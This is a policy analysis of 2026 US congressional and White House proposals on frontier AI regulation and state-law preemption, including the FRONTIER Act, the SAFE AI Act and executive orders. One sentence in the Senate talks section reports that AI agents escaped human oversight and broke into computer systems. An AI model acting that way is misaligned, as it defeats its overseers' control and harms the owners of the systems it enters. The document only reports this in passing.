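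This money is unlikely to have created the Republican leadership's position. House Republicans proposed their ten-year moratorium in May 2025, three months before Leading the Future launched, and Cruz and Sacks had argued for light regulation before that. Republicans also controlled Congress and the White House throughout the campaign, so a group that wanted a federal law had good reason to support them whatever their views. Individual donors from the industry gave to leaders of both parties. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists about $109,000 in donations to the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and $104,000 to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries.

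Money could still discourage Republicans from opposing the industry, but the clearest cases of Republicans giving up AI safety bills, in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, followed pressure from the White House. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored Utah's bill, campaigned against AI super PACs when he ran for the state Senate, and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

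A change in power in Congress is a better test than the 2026 results of why Leading the Future preferred Republicans. If the network now moves its support to Democrats, its earlier preference probably had more to do with who controlled Congress than with party. It ended the election with just over $20 million left to spend.

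## What federal rules has each party proposed since the order?

Members of both parties proposed federal rules for frontier AI developers in 2026, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. Most would require developers to plan for serious dangers and let outsiders check their work. The proposals differed much more on state laws. The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while two House texts released on 19 November would let states keep stronger rules.

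| Proposal (2026) | Sponsors | Main duties on frontier developers | Enforcement | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Trump administration | No new safety duties | Existing agencies | Bar on rules about AI development, with no end date |
| Blackburn's draft, March | 1 Republican | Duty of care; federal evaluation of advanced models | Lawsuits by officials and individuals | Ceiling on catastrophic risk |
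| Great American AI Act, June draft | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Safety plans; incident reports; outside verification | Up to $1 million a day | Three-year bar on laws about model development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Safety plans; incident reports; yearly audits; verification of the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders | Ceiling in July; floor in Trahan's November revision |
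| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Both parties | Duty of care | Power to demand proof of safety and block models | Ceiling |
| Anthropic's draft, October | None | Outside evaluation | Government must go to court to block a model | Ceiling on some laws |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican | Safety plans; incident reports; outside checks | Civil penalties; emergency power | Floor |

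### Two Republican plans from March

The December 2025 order called for a bill to preempt state AI laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a short list of recommendations without legislative text. It recommended that Congress bar states from regulating how companies develop AI, and from punishing a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection. They would also still control where companies build data centres and how state governments use AI.

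The administration did not want a new federal regulator. It asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies could understand the most capable models, but proposed no safety duties for the developers. If Congress had followed this advice, it would probably have overridden the AI safety laws of California and New York without replacing them. On catastrophic risk, the plan was similar to the 2025 moratorium but had no ten-year limit.

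Two days earlier, Marsha Blackburn had released a very different plan, a draft of nearly 300 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would place a duty of care on AI developers, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Federal officials, state officials and injured people could sue developers over defective products. Blackburn also wanted to repeal Section 230, protect people's voices and likenesses, and make developers of advanced models take part in a federal evaluation program like the one Hawley had proposed in 2025.

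In return, Blackburn's plan would have preempted state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models and most state laws on digital copies of people. This was consistent with her demand in 2025 that federal protections come before preemption. Both Republican plans would have displaced California's AI safety law, but Blackburn's would have replaced it with heavier federal duties.

### The June draft

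On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a text for comment rather than a formal bill. Two more members of each party joined them. The draft covers several subjects, including job training and cybersecurity, but puts its rules on frontier AI first.

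Those rules would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Developers would have to publish how they judge whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk". The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to explain how they protect model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and how they manage the risks of using a model inside the company. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification among the other requirements.

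A bipartisan draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI. A state could presumably punish an employer that used a hiring tool to discriminate, but not tell the tool's developer how to train it. The bar would act as a ceiling where the draft sets a federal rule, and as a moratorium where it does not.

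Trahan's office said that the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. "Federalized" is a milder word for preemption. Californians would have kept similar protections, but their legislators could not have strengthened them for three years. Trahan herself said that the threats from AI were growing by the day, which is a good argument for letting states respond, though the loss of that power might be small if the federal rules worked well.

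The bar on state laws also covered more than catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said it would apply to AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, and to part of another California law on watermarks in AI-generated content. These laws mainly inform the public about AI products, so critics could fairly say that a plan centred on safety would also remove consumer protections.

### Why leading House Democrats rejected it

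The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft the day it was released. Its leaders, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment." They had spent months consulting companies, unions and advocacy groups, and said many of those groups did not consider the draft a basis for productive discussion.

Preemption was the clearest obstacle. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, opposed it, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the policy group led by Brad Carson. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), Trahan had faced criticism over preemption before she released the text. ARI had run advertisements against it in her state. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would make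 federal standards the most that states could require, rather than the least.

Not all of the draft's critics disliked its safety rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but did not think it offered enough to justify preemption. He pointed out that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

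The coming election also gave Democrats a reason to wait, because they expected to win a House majority in five months and could then negotiate from a stronger position. Lieu said his commission would give Hakeem Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year, for use when Democrats controlled the House.

Lieu said the commission spoke only for itself. Three Democrats had put their names to the draft, so the dispute was among Democrats, not between the parties. Republican leaders did not endorse the draft either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to Brett Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee for legislation.

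### How the FRONTIER Act would work

In July, Obernolte and Trahan produced a shorter bill that dealt only with frontier models. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The bill would sort developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
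| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed verification organisation |

The spending test closes a gap in the June draft. A new company with $100 million in revenue that spent $2 billion on training models would have escaped the main duties of that draft and of California's SB 53, but it would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

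The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, which a company could do even if the plan were poor. A verification organisation judges whether the plan and the company's other precautions are good enough. A new under secretary of commerce would license these organisations and could revoke a licence if one lost its independence from the AI industry.

The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026) counts a model as "good enough" only if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $200 billion and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass easily. Many people would refuse that bargain, particularly if they bore the risk while others received the benefits. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits or the risk, so two honest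 verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding that the danger remained. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

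Biden's 2023 order gave the government no such power. But the FRONTIER Act would allow, not require, the secretary to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and no other federal official could do so. Its value in an emergency would depend heavily on the president's choice of secretary. The Commerce Department missed deadlines under the December 2025 order, which is a reason for caution about relying on the secretary to act.

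Another weakness of the bill is that the under secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

The July bill would block fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but possibly for longer, since Trahan's summary mentions no three-year limit. It would stop states from imposing duties on developers in only three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and verification, and incident reports. The bill directly targeted the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's training-data law would probably survive, as would state laws that protect minors or regulate how businesses use AI.

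Some earlier critics were satisfied. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on checking AI systems, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence". AVERI has an interest in a law that would create demand for verification, but the bill had in fact changed. The July bill's ceiling on regulation was also fairly high, since it included an emergency power and none of the three state laws has a comparable one.

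### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Senators from both parties were discussing a similar bargain by September. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws.

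ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped human oversight and broken into computer systems. They asked for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor. The signers included Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, so support for a floor was not confined to one side, though support from interest groups does not establish support among senators.

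*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled and negotiators might not introduce a bill before the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's continued opposition to regulation. Republican senators had to consider whether to back a bill that Trump might veto weeks before the election.

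Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another group of senators wanted the FTC to enforce disclosure by some AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). None of the Senate's proposals had gathered enough support.

The Senate found it easier to act on sexual deepfakes. In January it passed a bill by Dick Durbin that would let victims sue people who make or share them. The bill had not become law by August, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

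In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company had backed Illinois's audit law and given $20 million to Public First Action, so safety advocates expected a strong bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The drafts differ most in who could stop a dangerous model, and when. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop the model and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would first have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's draft also would not require evaluators to have a licence.

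The FRONTIER Act's short orders and quick hearings seem to handle the risks of delay and political abuse better than a requirement to go to court first. An AI system can do a great deal of damage while lawyers prepare a case. But the Act still leaves the first decision to a political appointee, and an administration that accuses AI companies of political bias might use emergency powers to punish a company it dislikes. A judge could prevent that, which is a respectable argument for going to court first.

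Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. No legislator had sponsored the draft, so it is evidence of what one developer wanted, not of either party's position.

### Why the November texts keep stronger state laws

On 19 November, just over two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They proposed requiring safety plans, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, along with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

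In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling." Maloy said it would leave room "for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." Her support is notable because Utah's House had shelved Doug Fiefia's AI safety bill in February after the White House objected. Utah could revive that bill under the SAFE AI Act.

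Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, released the same day, also left stronger state laws in place, probably in part because of the election. In June, she needed support from a Republican majority whose leaders wanted preemption. By November, Democrats were about to control which bills reached the floor, and the commission that had rejected her June draft would have far more influence.

By November, people who wanted safety rules also had more to lose from a federal ban on stricter state rules than they had in June. Illinois had enacted its audit requirement in July, and California had added two laws on auditors in September.

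A floor, however, would not relieve AI companies of state laws. A company that accepted the FRONTIER Act in July in exchange for that relief might oppose much the same duties in November if they came without it. Industry opposition could make it harder to win Republican votes in the Senate.

The SAFE AI Act is also at an early stage. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so details such as which companies it would cover could change.

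### What the White House did about frontier models

Trump's main action on frontier models in 2026 was an order he signed on 2 June, two days before the Great American AI Act appeared. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Executive Order 14409, is mostly about cyberattacks. It gave agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

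Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers could also work with officials to choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would use the model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The order binds federal agencies but not AI developers, and it expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. Biden had required developers to report tests for a wider range of dangers, while Trump's tests are voluntary and cover only cyber abilities. But Trump's tests may identify dangerous models better than Biden's approach, because they measure what a model can do rather than the number of computing operations used to train it.

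The June order did not change the administration's position on the states. It mentions state and local authorities only as possible recipients of cybersecurity tools. A White House fact sheet issued with it, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the December 2025 order among Trump's achievements.

On 29 September Trump signed another order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). A president can tell agencies which words to use but cannot rewrite a statute, so federal law still defines "artificial intelligence", and the FRONTIER Act uses that definition.

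The administration's accord with AI companies and its Super Intelligence Force do not change the states' legal position either, because neither is a federal statute or regulation. Voluntary promises can be useful if companies keep them, but as ARI and its partners complained in September, they apply only to the extent the companies allow.

Trump was less consistent about keeping the government out of the industry. In early June, Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take a 50% stake in major AI companies, with seats on their boards and the power to block harmful decisions. Trump said he would meet with companies to discuss giving the public a stake, and Roll Call called him a "perhaps unlikely supporter" of the idea. Sanders hoped to control the companies' decisions, while Trump spoke mainly of sharing their wealth.

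### What Democrats can do from January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and say they want to move quickly. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that they argue AI's rapid development requires action. Democrats disagree among themselves on how far to go.

Sanders wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado would rather keep racing China but regulate frontier models somewhat like nuclear weapons and aircraft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*. Hickenlooper has also suggested banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction. Representative George Whitesides of California rejects the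 choice between doing nothing and banning AI. He is starting an AI safety caucus with Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The caucus can build support for bills but has no formal power to advance them.

Senate Democrats also disagree about which committee should do the work. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee, arguing that Congress needed one panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Hickenlooper took up the idea on 19 November in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to become majority leader. The Associated Press described the proposal as part of a wider debate about the fastest way to regulate AI (*Senator proposes select committee on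 AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

A select committee could hire experts and give AI constant attention. Sen. Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that it would complement existing committees and help make Democrats the party Americans trust on AI (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). That second aim could make it harder to recruit Republicans. A new committee would also need time to hire staff and settle its role, so the Commerce Committee could start sooner. Select committees also usually cannot send bills to the floor.

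Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has proposed a stronger body, a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. The atomic energy committee could write legislation and oversee the government's nuclear programme, but critics eventually accused it of promoting the nuclear industry it was supposed to supervise, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

Ted Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee, so he will no longer decide which AI bills it considers, but he can still help filibuster them. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats, so they would need at least four more votes to reach the 60 that end a filibuster. Cruz is unlikely to vote for federal minimum standards, because he has long favoured preemption and opposed a new AI regulator. Hawley is more likely to, since he proposed his own bill on federal AI evaluation in 2025.

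Votes on chip exports show that large bipartisan majorities are possible when the subject is China. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The same month, despite David Sacks's opposition to the bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress review and block sales of such chips to China.

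Despite these majorities, members of Congress were still looking for Trump's approval in December as they considered stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). If Republicans wait for his approval on an issue where they agree with Democrats, they are unlikely to defy him easily over safety rules for American companies.

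Trump can veto any AI bill that reaches him, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If all 100 senators voted, 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to join them. Trump would be more likely to sign a bill with a federal ceiling, because it would give him the preemption he has sought since 2025, but many Democrats would oppose it.

Democrats could also attach safety rules to a bill that Trump needs, as Republican leaders tried to do with preemption in the 2025 defence bill. He could still veto the bill, but he would lose everything else in it.
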